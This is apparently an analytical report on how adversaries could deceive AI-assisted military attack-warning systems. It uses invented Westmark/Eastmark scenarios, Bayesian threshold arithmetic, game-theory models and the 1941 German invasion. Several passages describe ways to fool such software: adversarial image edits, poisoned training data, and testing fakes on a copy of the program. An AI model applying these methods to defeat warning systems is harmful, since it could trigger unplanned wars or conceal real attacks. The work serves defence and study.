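# Deceiving military AI that judges whether an attack is imminent

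## What an attack-warning system decides and how it can be deceived

Indications and warning is the branch of intelligence that tries to warn a government when another state is preparing to attack. Analysts watch for preparations such as moving ammunition forward or cancelling leave, and use them to estimate whether an attack is coming and how soon. The result is an imminence assessment, a judgement by people or software of how likely an attack is within a short stated time. Armed forces and intelligence services have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this work, mainly because satellites, intercepted signals and the open internet produce far more material than analysts can read.

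Governments act on these assessments by calling up reserves, moving aircraft, issuing threats, and sometimes striking first. A preemptive strike is a first strike against an attack that the striker believes is imminent, while a preventive strike is one against a threat that the striker expects to mature later. Lawyers dispute how near and how certain an attack must be to justify preemption. Because preemption depends directly on the imminence assessment, a rival who can corrupt the assessment could start a war that nobody had planned or hide one that is coming.

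### From indicator to decision

Attack warning begins with a list of indicators, which are observable events that are more likely if a state is preparing an attack than if it is not. *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, a Cold War article by Patton that the CIA declassified in 1995, describes how American analysts sorted these events by how close they stood to an attack. Furthest from an attack were actions that build up a particular military capability, which a state might take without any commitment to use it. Next came steps to ready the country for any eventuality, then the alerting and positioning of forces for specific operations, and finally the things that happen just before the attack itself. For example, embassy staff in Moscow might notice closed subway stations and fire engines missing from their usual places, which would support a suspicion that civil-defence preparations were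 far advanced. Late-stage actions tend to be urgent and require a lot of resources, so a state that takes them has probably committed itself. Faking them usually requires a lot of resources too, which makes them harder to use for deception.

*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) describes warning as a chain of four links, borrowed from the strategist Thomas Mahnken, and a warning can fail at any of them. When an enemy does something, the watching state either collects evidence of it or misses it. Analysts then interpret the evidence, rightly or wrongly. Decision-makers either act on that interpretation or do not. Any action they take either helps or makes matters worse.

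Fusion is the combining of reports from several sensors or sources into one assessment. A photograph of tanks at a railhead is weak evidence of an imminent attack on its own, but stronger when combined with an intercepted order and a sudden demand for blood supplies. Patton's colleagues fused reports using card files, wall charts and a committee. They screened material from Friday to Monday, met on Wednesday and sent out a printed report the following Friday. In a crisis, the committee sometimes got a conclusion to the White House within an hour of being summoned.

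Fusion produces an assessed probability of attack, even if no one writes down a number. The system raises an alarm or endorses action when that probability exceeds a threshold. The right threshold depends on how the harm from a missed attack compares with the harm from a false alarm, so a sensible government sets it much lower for recalling officers from leave than for bombing an airfield. Patton described a graded scale of warnings: a general warning that might convey only unease, a contingent warning that hostilities may be imminent if the rival also takes a particular step, and an unconditional warning.

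The alarm still has to reach someone and persuade them to act. Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, reviewed decades of American definitions and found that they repeatedly required a warning to be communicated, timely and persuasive. John Bird, once the US national intelligence officer for warning, called warning that comes too late "entertainment". People who are warned too early learn to ignore the next warning. The human official who makes the final decision may also already be committed to a policy that the warning contradicts.

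### Where AI enters

Software can now help with each of these steps. Image-recognition programs pick out vehicles and aircraft in satellite photographs. Anomaly detectors learn what is normal for a place, such as how many trains reach a depot each night, and flag deviations. Forecasting models turn many such inputs into a score or a probability. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, translate and summarise reports and can draft scenarios for analysts to test.

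*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) sorts forecasting models by how far ahead they look. Some score countries for political instability and are claimed to work up to two years ahead. Others forecast the outcome of an expected event, such as an election, and work best over weeks. A third group uses imagery, news and social media to predict where something will happen, often no more than a week ahead. These models come closest to assessing whether an attack is imminent, and their users have concentrated on places such as Ukraine and the Taiwan Strait. The researchers conducted their interviews in late 2024. They found no AI system that could consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints and described the work as still mainly human, though these findings will have dated quickly. Some interviewees thought analysts should treat a model's output as one more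 piece of data, not as finished intelligence.

Analysts no longer have to specify in advance which indicators a model should use, because training can identify the informative ones. Balakrishnan and colleagues count this as a strength. It means an opponent cannot simply study the analysts' list of indicators. But the analysts may not know which indicators the model uses either, and will have trouble telling which faked event changed the score.

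Doubts about machine judgement are much older than any of these models. Patton mentioned proposals for an electronic device that would give a "temperature" reading of danger, with a predicted time and place. His colleagues hesitated because the information was uncertain and the weight to give each item was even more so, though he did not want to rule the idea out forever. In *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence*, written in 1972, the American analyst Cynthia Grabo argued that a good deception builds a case that looks more probable than the truth. A computer weighs the quantity of evidence, which a deceiver can supply, while an analyst who sees through the deception relies on something closer to intuition. Grabo also thought that the person who chose the computer's inputs, probably someone fairly junior, might influence the outcome more than the policymaker did.

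Part of that argument is out of date, because a current language model can read raw reports in bulk without a clerk to code each one, and an analyst can ask it whether a story looks too neat. The point about plausibility does not seem outdated, but only experiments can determine how far it still holds.

### Ambiguous and unambiguous warning

American planners have long distinguished ambiguous warning, when military preparations are visible but might still be an exercise or a bluff, from unambiguous warning, when the final preparations are under way and war is clearly about to begin. The distinction is hard to apply. Copple recalls a meeting at which US officers spent more than ninety minutes trying to define unambiguous warning and left with stronger and more divergent views.

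The Russian invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is a clear example of warning that came in stages. In Copple's account, American and British intelligence services warned their governments three months ahead. Russian forces then moved towards the border, which was an ambiguous warning. The last, tactical warning came on 19 February, days before the first bombardment, from field hospitals near the border. The invasion still surprised Germany and France, because they did not believe that Vladimir Putin was serious.

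Copple concludes that armed forces should base their plans on ambiguous warning, because clear warning may never arrive, and regards the newer labels "warning of war" and "warning of attack" as only a partial improvement. The advice suits the historical cases behind it, in which the victim failed to see the attack coming. It seems right for mobilising reserves or dispersing ships, but it would be dangerous for a first strike, because a government that will strike on ambiguous evidence is easy to provoke.

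### Two errors an opponent can cause

Provoking deception means faking indicators of an imminent attack when nobody is planning one, in order to cause a false alarm. Masking deception means hiding real preparations, or explaining them away, so that the assessment stays below the threshold and the system misses the attack.

Suppose two states, Westmark and Eastmark, face each other across a river. On an ordinary day, Westmark's warning software estimates a 5 per cent chance that Eastmark will attack within the next week. If the estimate passes 60 per cent, the software recommends air strikes on Eastmark's airfields and bridging equipment. (The numbers are invented.) A quarrel breaks out over an island in the river, and Eastmark sends two brigades to the bank to show resolve, but does not intend to cross.

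A third state wants both countries weakened. It forges an order cancelling all leave and plants it on an Eastmark network that it knows Westmark is reading. It runs transmitters that imitate a corps headquarters and fills social media with worried posts from fictitious families of soldiers. Its agents put inflatable pontoons in a wood near the water. No single item would convince anyone, but the fusion software treats the four as independent sources that agree, and the figure climbs to 70 per cent. Westmark's defence minister has a one-page summary, a clear recommendation and a few hours to decide. The minister orders the strikes, which start a war that Eastmark had not planned.

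Now suppose Eastmark does intend to cross. For four autumns it has held a large exercise at the river and sent everyone home afterwards. This is conditioning, which means repeating harmless preparations until the watcher stops treating them as a warning. In the fifth autumn it announces the exercise as usual. Bridging units travel at night and wait in warehouses, radio operators left at the home garrisons keep up normal traffic, and Eastmark's diplomats propose talks about the island. Westmark's anomaly detector has learned to classify forty thousand troops at the river in October as normal. The figure stays at 15 per cent, and no alarm sounds before Eastmark crosses.

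Provoking deception has to withstand close inspection, because Westmark will point every camera it has at that wood once the figure jumps. The fakes need to last only until somebody acts, so anything that hurries the decision helps the deceiver. Masking deception has to hide or explain real forces, usually too many to conceal completely, so a good cover story may do more than camouflage. The masker is nearly always the future attacker or an ally. A provoker could be a third state, an armed group, or a faction inside either government that wants the war.

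The remedies also conflict. If Westmark lowers its threshold to 40 per cent after a surprise attack, it will catch more masked attacks, but an adversary will find it easier to provoke a false alarm.

Everything in the river story could have fooled human analysts, but an opponent has additional ways to deceive software. They can change what a program reports by altering an image in ways a person would never notice, or plant false material in the data from which a model learns. Balakrishnan and colleagues list identifying hidden, poisoned or corrupted data among the critical technical challenges for AI in warning. They add that people with deceptive intentions are difficult to capture in training data.

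### Errors, jamming and pretexts

Eastmark's two brigades might push the figure past 60 per cent without any deception, perhaps because the software counted one convoy twice. The resulting strikes would be just as real, but preventing honest errors differs from preventing deception. Honest errors follow no plan, so better testing and additional sensors can reduce them. But a deceiver picks the weak spot, watches the reaction and adapts, and additional sources may all contain the same false information.

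Jamming removes information, and the operators of a jammed radar generally know that they cannot see, whereas a deceived radar shows them a clear but false picture. The distinction is not sharp, since an attacker may jam a radar to hide its activity, and a sudden blackout is itself a possible sign of attack.

A government that has already chosen war may also fabricate a pretext, such as a staged raid on its own border post. It does this to persuade its public, parliament or allies, and nobody has deceived its warning system. Outsiders may struggle to tell this apart from a real deception afterwards, because a government that struck first on false evidence has a strong incentive to claim it was fooled.

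### Days and weeks, not minutes

This report concerns strategic imminence assessment, which covers days to weeks and draws on many sources of uneven quality. Missile-launch detection is a separate task that uses a small number of infrared satellites and radars to register a missile already in flight, when only minutes remain. Patton made a similar distinction between strategic warning, which is deduced from an enemy's preparations, and operational warning, which comes largely by mechanical means once enemy operations have begun. Compared with launch detection, strategic assessment gives a deceiver more channels to use, some of them open to anyone with an internet connection, but it also gives the defender more time to check the evidence.

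The terms "tactical warning" and "strategic warning" do not have fixed meanings. Proctor found that "tactical warning" in the Cold War meant notice that hostilities had begun, at any point between launch and impact. More recent writers use it for threats days or weeks away and keep "strategic" for those months or years away. By the more recent definition, much of what follows would count as tactical.

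### The evidence

No confirmed case of either deception against a modern AI warning system is publicly known. This is weak evidence that the systems are safe, because they are new and secret, and neither a successful deceiver nor an embarrassed victim has much reason to publish. Anyone judging the danger has to rely on indirect evidence, none of which covers the whole chain from a planted report to a strike. Researchers have used formal models to work out what an opponent gains by manipulating a warning threshold. The historical record includes attacks that states hid from those watching for them, and false warnings that moved states towards war. Records of warning systems in service show what governments have let software do. In laboratories, researchers have attacked sensors, fusion software and language models, while others have tested how people and models act on a warning, or how well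 anyone can detect a deception. The law also bears on what a state must know before it may strike first.

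## Formal models of a warning threshold that an opponent can manipulate

A government that watches for an attack has to decide how sure it must be before it strikes first. Formal models express that decision mathematically and show what a deceiver gains by raising or lowering the government's estimate of the likelihood of an attack. Building a model requires stating what each side knows and wants, and the conclusions often depend on those assumptions. A model cannot show whether such a deception has ever happened.

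### The threshold as a bet

Let p be the assessed probability that a rival will attack in the coming week. If the government strikes and no attack was coming, it suffers a loss W, which covers the casualties, the retaliation and a war that it started for nothing. If it waits and the attack comes, it suffers as well, but a first strike would have prevented only part of that damage. Call the preventable part M. The expected cost of striking by mistake is (1 − p) × W, and the expected cost of waiting by mistake is p × M. Striking is the better bet when p × M is the larger of the two, which rearranges to:

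act if p > W / (W + M)

The economist Schelling (1980) states the same rule as odds in a footnote. A player should attack when the odds that the other side will attack exceed the loss from wrongly attacking divided by the loss from wrongly holding back.

Westmark, the invented state whose software recommends air strikes when it estimates a 60 per cent chance of attack, acts as though a needless strike were one and a half times as bad as M, the preventable harm from a missed attack. For recalling officers from leave, the threshold is 1 per cent if a needless recall does 1 unit of harm and an unprepared army leads to 99. M also depends on how much harm a strike can prevent. If Westmark has dispersed its aircraft so well that most would survive a surprise attack, striking first prevents little, so M shrinks and the threshold rises towards 100 per cent.

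The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if an attack is coming than if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability, multiplies the odds of attack by this ratio. Westmark starts with a 5 per cent probability of attack, or odds of 1 to 19, so it needs evidence with a combined ratio of 28.5 to reach its threshold of 60 per cent. A threshold of 40 per cent would require a ratio of 12.7, and a threshold of 90 per cent would require 171.

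To cause an alarm, a provoker has to supply fakes that Westmark will treat as worth at least 28.5. To prevent one, a masker has to keep the genuine evidence below that level. If Westmark raises its threshold from 60 to 90 per cent, the provoker's fakes have to be worth six times as much, and the masker can let out genuine evidence worth six times as much without causing an alarm. Schelling describes the same trade-off in a radar that can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. More money and ingenuity can reduce both errors, but on a given budget, reducing one usually increases the other.

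### Three sources that agree

Governments usually try to avoid this trade-off by using more sources. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of attack in any week is 0.1 per cent, or about one attack in twenty years. Westmark has three sources, each of which reports preparations in 95 per cent of attack weeks and in 1 per cent of quiet weeks. The sources err independently, so a false report from one doesn't make a false report from another more likely.

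In a million such weeks, about 1,000 are attack weeks, and all three sources report in 857 of those. In the 999,000 quiet weeks, all three give false reports by coincidence only about once. When all three report, the chance of attack is therefore 857 in 858, or about 99.9 per cent. One report alone raises the chance from 0.1 per cent to about 9 per cent, and a second raises it to 90 per cent.

If an opponent attempts a provoking deception in 0.5 per cent of quiet weeks, and half of those attempts trigger all three sources, there are about 2,500 more quiet weeks in which all three report an attack. Real attacks then account for 857 of roughly 3,350 unanimous alarms, so the chance of attack given a unanimous alarm falls from 99.9 per cent to about 26 per cent. The sensors are as good as before, but one person's plan can now cause three false reports that previously required three separate accidents.

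Masking similarly weakens silence as evidence that no attack is coming. Without masking, all three sources miss only one attack in 8,000, so a quiet week lowers the chance of attack from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8 million. If masking cuts each source's report rate to 30 per cent, all three miss about a third of attacks, and a quiet week lowers the chance only to about 1 in 2,800. Silence is also much less reassuring if Westmark merely suspects that Eastmark might mask its preparations. Even if only one attacker in ten does so, a quiet week lowers the chance of attack only to about 1 in 28,000.

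| Who deceives | Chance of attack if all three report | Chance of attack if none reports |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 99.9% | about 1 in 8 million |
| A provoker, in 0.5% of quiet weeks | 26% | about 1 in 8 million |
| Every real attacker, by masking | 96% | about 1 in 2,800 |
| Both | 1% | about 1 in 2,800 |

The bottom row has the oddest result. If every competent attacker hides its preparations and a few provokers advertise fake ones, then three strong, unanimous reports probably indicate fake preparations. Cynthia Grabo complained that a good deception looks more probable than the truth, and here that follows from simple counting.

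### The cap on corroboration

The same reasoning applies to any number of sources, not just three. Let d be the chance that somebody attempts a deception in a quiet week, and s the chance that the attempt triggers every source the government has. All the sources will then report in at least a fraction d × s of quiet weeks. In an attack week, the chance that they all report is at most 1, so the likelihood ratio of unanimous agreement cannot exceed 1 / (d × s).

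In the example d × s is 0.25 per cent, which makes the ceiling 400. If the chance of attack starts at 0.1 per cent, agreement among sources cannot raise the estimate above 29 per cent, even if the government has a thousand perfect sources. For the estimate to exceed 50 per cent, successful deceptions have to be rarer than attacks. For it to exceed Westmark's 60 per cent threshold, they have to occur in fewer than one quiet week in 1,500. Records probably could not support an estimate that small, because a government would need data from decades of quiet weeks and would have to know about the deceptions that worked.

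A crisis makes an attack more likely, but it is also when a provoker has most reason to attempt deception. Suppose the weekly chance of attack rises to 5 per cent. If deception is still as rare as before, the chance of attack after three reports is now 95 per cent. If the chance of attempted deception also rises, to 10 per cent, the chance of attack after the same three reports is 47 per cent, and Westmark should hold its fire.

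The defender needs a source that the deceiver cannot reach. If a fourth source is as fallible as the others but immune to this deception, its report raises the 26 per cent to 97 per cent. One such source provides stronger evidence than any number of compromised ones. Raising the threshold is a crude answer to provocation because it discounts all evidence equally, including the report that nobody could have faked, whereas a better estimate of p would discount only the doubtful reports.

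### Signs that are hard to fake

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis divided what states say and do into signals and indices. A signal, such as a diplomatic note, has meaning only because people agree on it, so a liar can send it as easily as an honest state. An index is a sign that observers believe is inherently connected to what a state can do or intends to do, so it seems hard to fake. *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) draws a similar line, granting that manoeuvres can deceive but saying they have "an evidential quality that mere speech has not".

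In the terms of the last section, an index is evidence with a small d × s. Patton's closed subway stations and missing fire engines would be examples. But a sign gets its value from the belief that it is hard to fake, so a deceiver who learns which signs the other side trusts has a strong reason to put a lot of resources into faking them.

Software complicates the distinction. A corps on the move is an index because moving one takes fuel and thousands of people. But a warning program receives only image files, intercepted text and database entries, and somebody who can alter those may be able to fake a corps with little effort. Analysts who choose their own indicators can at least rank them by how hard they would be to fake. If training has picked the indicators, as it often does in newer forecasting models, perhaps nobody has ranked them this way.

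A good track record can also mislead. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, studied when to use a resource such as a double agent, a cracked code or a sudden change in standard procedure. Using it risks revealing it, so a rational owner lets minor occasions pass. Axelrod showed that, in his model, the best policy is to use the resource as soon as the stakes reach a certain threshold.

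He illustrates this with dice. His figures fit a game in which a player loses the amount showing on every roll he lets pass, then wins double the amount showing on the one roll where he uses his surprise. Using it on the first roll earns $7 on average. Waiting for a three or better earns an average of $8.25, the highest of any strategy. Waiting for a six loses an average of $3, because the losses from the earlier rolls exceed the prize.

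A source's reliability in ordinary weeks is little evidence of its reliability when an attack is imminent. A double agent who has told the truth for four years may have been earning trust to exploit later. Leaders may therefore be most overconfident about predicting a rival when the stakes are largest. Axelrod adds that better observation technology may increase the potential for deception, which would happen if people trust a good camera more and the opponent has learned how to fool it.

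In remarks published by the Ford School of Public Policy as *Robert Axelrod*, Axelrod describes two properties that determine the best time for a cyber attack. Stealth is the chance that a flaw stays undiscovered after it is used, and persistence is the chance that it survives if nobody uses it. His example is malware that disrupted centrifuges while showing the control room that they were spinning at the correct speed, a masking deception against a monitoring system. A flaw in a military classifier that its owners rarely retrain would be highly persistent, so a patient opponent would save it for a war. Frequent retraining would shorten the flaw's life but also push the opponent to use it sooner. *Dynamic Deception* (2016) models an informed player who gives away his knowledge by acting on it. The noisier his rival's view of his actions, the longer he can exploit that knowledge unnoticed.

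Axelrod assumes that the stakes arise independently of what the deceiver does. This assumption fits a spy waiting for a war to start, but it fits a provoker less well because the provoker's fakes help create the crisis in which they will matter. A provoker therefore doesn't have to wait for high stakes to arise on their own.

### Why people believe an enemy's cheap lie

Some deceptions use messages that anybody could fake, rather than attacking an index. Their success is puzzling, since an enemy has every reason to lie. A standard result in game theory covers two sides with opposed interests, where one can send the other a message about its plans that is as easy to send when false as when true. If the message gave the receiver useful information, the receiver would benefit and the sender would lose, so the sender would stop sending informative messages. In equilibrium, where each side responds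 as well as it can to the other, the receiver ignores the message.

Real enemies don't always ignore signals that their opponents would want them to see. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational*, gives the example of the dummy army that the Allies placed in the Thames Estuary before D-Day. The Germans could have reasoned that the Allies would want them to see it, yet they overdefended Calais while the Allies landed in Normandy. Crawford also cites an episode from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, in which a fleeing general, Cao Cao, sees campfires along the worse of two escape routes. Because he has learned to expect lies, he concludes that his pursuer must be bluffing and takes that route into the ambush that the fires had honestly signaled.

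Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, explains such cases by dropping the assumption that everyone reasons perfectly. Some players follow simple habits, and calculating players exploit them. For example, suppose half of all watchers take a message at face value, a fifth assume the opposite and the rest ignore it. A lie then fools half of them, while telling the truth as a double bluff fools only a fifth, so lying works better. In some of the cases Crawford analyses, the calculating players are not fooled themselves.

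He also asks why the Allies didn't feint at Normandy and land at Calais, which would have been the greater prize. Part of the answer may be that the Germans already thought Calais likely, so by Bayes' rule it took less fake evidence to convince them of an attack there than of one at Normandy. Likewise, a provoker needs less fake evidence to convince a victim who already half expects an attack.

In Crawford's model, the deceiver doesn't know which kind of watcher he faces, so he has to choose what works best on average. An opponent facing a warning program could remove that uncertainty by testing false messages on a copy of it, or on a similar program, and seeing whether the score rises. If it always rises, the program matches the trusting watcher in the model, and the opponent doesn't need double or triple bluffs.

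### Two sides that fear each other

In the model so far, one side watches and the other deceives. In practice Eastmark also has a warning system pointed at Westmark, and each system treats an alert on the other side as a sign of a possible attack. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether this kind of feedback could turn a small temptation to strike into a large one. He pictured an armed householder who meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar left quietly, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to.

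Schelling's first attempt to model this gave both sides a payoff of 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one and 0 if both attack at once. Each side also had a fixed chance of attacking for no good reason, such as madness or a mistake, and both sides knew these chances. If each chance is 20 per cent, both sides hold back. Once either passes 50 per cent, both attack immediately. (The threshold rule gives the same 50 per cent, because W and M are both 0.5.) Surprisingly, layers of "he thinks that I think" add nothing between these two outcomes, because calculating players who know the basic risks either have a reason to attack or can see that nobody does.

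The spiral appears once the model includes imperfect warning systems. A more sensitive system detects more real attacks but also produces more false alarms, which would lead the side using it to attack. If Westmark believes Eastmark has become more dangerous, it makes its system more sensitive. That makes Westmark more likely to attack by accident, so Eastmark makes its own system more sensitive too. Sensitivity levels off if the two sides respond weakly to each other and keeps rising if they respond strongly.

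Suppose that when each side sees the other's chance of attacking rise by one percentage point, its own rises by half a point. A provoker's fake that initially raises Westmark's chance of attacking by one point will have raised it by 1.3 points once both sides have finished adjusting. If each side responds with nine-tenths of a point, the same fake raises it by 5.3 points. If each responds with a full point, the adjustments never stop. The provoker needs to fool only one side. After that, honest reports are enough to continue the escalation, because each government correctly observes that the other has become more dangerous.

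Both sides end up worse off than if they had left their systems less sensitive. Schelling finds that, under some conditions, two equally trustworthy rivals would do best to have no warning systems at all, provided they could enforce the deal. They mostly can't, because a rival may be able to count Westmark's radars but cannot see how long Westmark will wait to be sure or what risks it will accept in an emergency. Schelling suggests that a richer state might pay to make its enemy's warning system less prone to false alarms. He also warns that some technical improvements could make matters worse by leading both sides to choose more sensitive settings.

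His model optimistically assumes that governments adjust their settings smoothly and see the risks clearly. The weaker claim, that a false alarm does more harm when the other side is watching how you react, does not depend on this assumption.

### Why anyone would want to be struck

Provoking deception invites an attack on the deceiver, but a state might accept this for several reasons. If Westmark strikes first and investigators find inflatable pontoons in a wood, Westmark looks like the aggressor, and Eastmark may gain allies, sanctions against its enemy or a legal excuse for a war it already wanted. The strike also reveals Westmark's secret air bases and active radars, and uses up some of its limited stock of missiles on empty warehouses. A deceiver who wants only to learn how Westmark reacts may stop at provoking an alert, which reveals a good deal without killing anyone.

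A state may also fake preparations as a bluff, hoping the other side will back down. Schelling lists spoofing among the acts that make everyone less sure a limited war will stay limited, and this shared risk can persuade an opponent to give way. The bluffing state doesn't want a strike, but Westmark's software can't distinguish its fakes from those of a state that does.

The motive to trigger a false alarm is strongest for a party that would suffer little in the resulting war, because even a modest gain makes the attempt worthwhile. Cold War strategists used the term catalytic war for a war that a third party sets off between two countries. The third party may be a rival of both countries or a faction within one of them, such as an army command that fears peace talks.

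Baliga and Sjöström built the most complete model of this in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*. Two leaders each choose a hawkish or a dovish action. Being hawkish lowers a leader's payoff by c, a number that only that leader knows. A hawk who faces a dove gains μ, and a dove who faces a hawk loses d. If d is larger than μ, each leader is more willing to be hawkish when the other is more likely to be. Rearranging the payoffs shows that a wavering leader, whose c lies between μ and d, does better as a hawk if the probability that the other side will be hawkish exceeds (c − μ) / (d − μ). This is W / (W + M) again, with W equal to c − μ and M equal to d − c.

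The model then adds a provocateur in Eastmark who wants its leader to be hawkish and knows that leader's c. He can only make a public gesture. If the leader would be hawkish anyway, or would stay dovish even after a gesture, making one would only antagonise Westmark, so he keeps quiet. He makes it only when the leader would otherwise be dovish but will turn hawkish if Westmark seems likely to. Westmark's leader understands this and expects Eastmark to be hawkish after a gesture, so Westmark is likely to be hawkish too. Eastmark's leader anticipates that response and turns hawkish, as Westmark expected.

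An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Let μ be 2 and d be 6, and let each leader's c be drawn uniformly from 0 to 10. Without the provocateur, each leader is hawkish a third of the time. There is an 11 per cent chance that both are hawkish and a 44 per cent chance of peace, meaning that neither is. The provocateur can tip only a leader whose c lies between about 3.4 and 4.4, and so makes the gesture about a tenth of the time. When that happens, Eastmark's leader always turns hawkish and Westmark's does so in 60 per cent of cases. Overall, the provocateur raises the chance that both leaders are hawkish to 18 per cent and lowers the chance of peace to 36 per cent.

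The provocateur does harm even when he makes no gesture, because Westmark can then infer that Eastmark's leader is not one of those whom a gesture would have tipped into acting hawkishly. Those leaders would all have been dovish without a provocateur, so ruling them out makes Eastmark's leader look slightly more threatening. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the dog that did not bark in the Sherlock Holmes story. Every type of leader in both countries would be better off without the provocateur, including the Eastmark hawks who share his views.

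The two leaders don't agree to ignore the provocateur because neither can trust the other's appeal for calm. Each wants the other to be dovish whatever his own plans are, so the appeal doesn't reveal what the leader making it intends to do. A leader who ignores a provocation may also look weak at home, and the model predicts a worse outcome if leaders gain popularity by responding.

Provocation fails if aggression by one side makes the other back down, because the provocateur then cannot make both leaders more hawkish at once. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) traces whether leaders respond to aggression by backing down or escalating to military conditions. Fear makes them more aggressive when they would lose little in a conflict and gain a large advantage by moving first. Provocation is therefore likely to be most effective when governments are already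 most tempted to preempt.

Unlike in the river story, nobody in the model holds a false belief. Westmark expects Eastmark to turn hawkish, and it does. Baliga and Sjöström had in mind public acts such as Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in 2000 or the militant attack on India's parliament in 2001, where everyone could see what had happened. A forged order cancelling leave, by contrast, works by deceiving Westmark, and it stops working if Westmark discovers the forgery. Their result therefore shows that a third party can start a conflict between two rational governments without fooling either, but not how much more a third party could do with forgeries.

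### What the opponent has to know

Many of these strategies require the deceiver to know something about the victim's threshold. Baliga and Sjöström assume that the provocateur knows the Eastmark leader's c exactly, which amounts to knowing the threshold. They also consider a provocateur who does not know c, for whom provocation is a gamble because Westmark may turn hawkish while Eastmark's leader stays peaceful. The gamble improves when tension is high and both sides are already close to acting. The provocateur's ignorance of the threshold therefore protects the victim less in a crisis than in calm periods.

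The most relevant recent model, from Budkuley and Choudhari's *Interactive Bayesian Deception under Strategic Timing* (2026), makes the value of this knowledge easy to calculate. A receiver watches a stream of signals for a hidden change, and a sender who knows when the change occurs designs those signals. The receiver incurs a fixed penalty for a false alarm and a penalty for every period of delay after a real change, and can take a closer look for an extra penalty. In the opening example, an investment fund hides the failure of an asset from a rating agency, which is a masking problem. Budkuley and Choudhari find that the receiver's best policy is to raise the alarm once the probability that the change has happened passes a threshold, although that threshold can move as beliefs shift.

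In Budkuley and Choudhari's worked example, the receiver starts with a 20 per cent belief that the change will come in the first period, and acts at 30 per cent. Without signals, the receiver never acts in that period. The sender can design signals that move the belief to zero a third of the time and to exactly 30 per cent the other two-thirds. The sender is rewarded only when an alarm is correct, and honest signals would earn the same reward, so the example doesn't show that the sender gains by lying. It would show this if the sender were rewarded for any alarm, true or false, as a provoker would want. Honest signals would then produce an alarm 20 per cent of the time, and the designed ones 67 per cent of the time.

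In this example, the receiver correctly believes that each alarm has a 30 per cent chance of reflecting a real change. The sender sends as many false alarms for each true one as the threshold allows. In general, if the receiver understands how the sender chooses the signals, the alarm rate cannot exceed the starting probability divided by the threshold. For Westmark, with a starting probability of 5 per cent and a threshold of 60 per cent, the limit is an alarm in one week in twelve. Lowering the threshold to 40 per cent raises the limit to one week in eight.

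To reach the limit, the sender must know the threshold precisely. If the receiver in the example acts at 31 per cent, signals that bring it only to 30 per cent do not cause an alarm. A cautious sender might aim for 50 per cent, and could then cause an alarm only 40 per cent of the time. Keeping the threshold secret can therefore reduce how often the sender causes an alarm, but does not prevent it entirely.

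Maskers also benefit from knowing where the threshold is. In *Spies in a Barrel* (bin Oslan and Johnson, 2024), foreign agents limit their activity to reduce the chance of discovery, and states intervene only when espionage passes a threshold that both sides tacitly understand. An army could similarly keep each week's build-up just below the level that last triggered an alert.

An opponent could learn a military threshold by sending two brigades to the river and seeing whether Westmark's aircraft move, or by recruiting somebody who maintains the software. It could also estimate W and M, since both sides know roughly what a war would cost. Keeping the threshold secret to hinder a provoker may cause more accidents, because a peaceful rival cannot avoid crossing a line it doesn't know about. Changing the threshold at random would have the same drawback. It seems more useful to keep secret which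 sources the system trusts, because a peaceful rival doesn't need to know that.

Closer inspection helps the defender without this drawback. Budkuley and Choudhari argue that a receiver who can choose what to inspect limits what the sender can gain. If the minister can wait an afternoon, a drone flight over the wood would show whether the pontoons are inflatable.

All of these results assume a receiver with more understanding than a trained classifier has. Budkuley and Choudhari's receiver shares the sender's starting probabilities and knows the sender's policy because the sender commits to it in advance, whereas real deceivers don't announce theirs. A classifier also doesn't account for a sender unless its builders included deception in its training. Its score may not be a true probability either, and can be 70 per cent in weeks when the real chance of attack is 5 per cent. The limit on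 alarms does not apply to such a program, so a provoker could set it off as often as he could make the fakes. An analyst who knows about the danger can restore some protection by treating the score as one report and asking how often an opponent could have produced it. To do this, the analyst needs an estimate of s for the particular program, which researchers can get only by attacking it.

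## Historical cases: attacks hidden from the side that was watching for them

Attackers have often hidden their preparations from governments that feared invasion. Nobody can run an experiment on such a government, but historians can sometimes compare what the attacker did with what the victim believed. The Soviet Union in 1941 and Israel in 1973 and 2023 were all watching the right enemy and had accurate information before the attack. In each case, people made the final judgement, so these cases mainly show how masking deception works on people.

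### Germany and the Soviet Union, 1941

Soviet intelligence had plenty of information about German troop numbers near the border, plans leaking from Berlin, and warnings that named a date. *What Stalin Knew*, a Publishers Weekly review of a book by the former CIA officer David Murphy, mentions Soviet spies in the German government who reported invasion plans, agents in Eastern Europe who saw the soldiers heading east, and warnings from Britain and the United States. Even an American journalist in Berlin, Louis Lochner, heard in late May that the Germans would march at 3 a.m. on the fourth Sunday in June, and his informant had the right day. *Stratagem* (Whaley, 1969) quotes Lochner's account.

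Germany could not have concealed the nearly 4 million men it was assembling on a 1,000-mile front, as WW2 Today's *'Exercises' on the Russian border* points out, so it gave false reasons for their presence. In February the high command began Operations Shark and Harpoon, which Ziemke, in *Stalin Deceived*, describes as simulated preparations for an invasion of Britain from France and Norway. An imminent landing in Britain would make another war in the east seem unlikely. According to a second story, the army on the Soviet border was there to extort concessions, and Hitler would issue an ultimatum first. Two days before the attack, German officers were still keeping up the cover stories even among their own troops.

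The warnings that named a date lost much of their value without any deception. Germany postponed the invasion, so agents who had correctly reported an earlier date appeared to have been wrong. Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo, was one of them. Whaley counts at least five surprise attacks, including this one, in which the attacker's delays discredited accurate warnings.

Stalin concluded that Germany was preparing to blackmail him. Weapons and Warfare, a military-history website, describes heaps of Soviet intelligence reports that predicted both war and blackmail, and if Germany was planning blackmail, it might not attack. Stalin complained that disinformation had contaminated his intelligence. He was right, but he could not tell which reports were affected, and he dismissed whatever he chose not to believe as disinformation.

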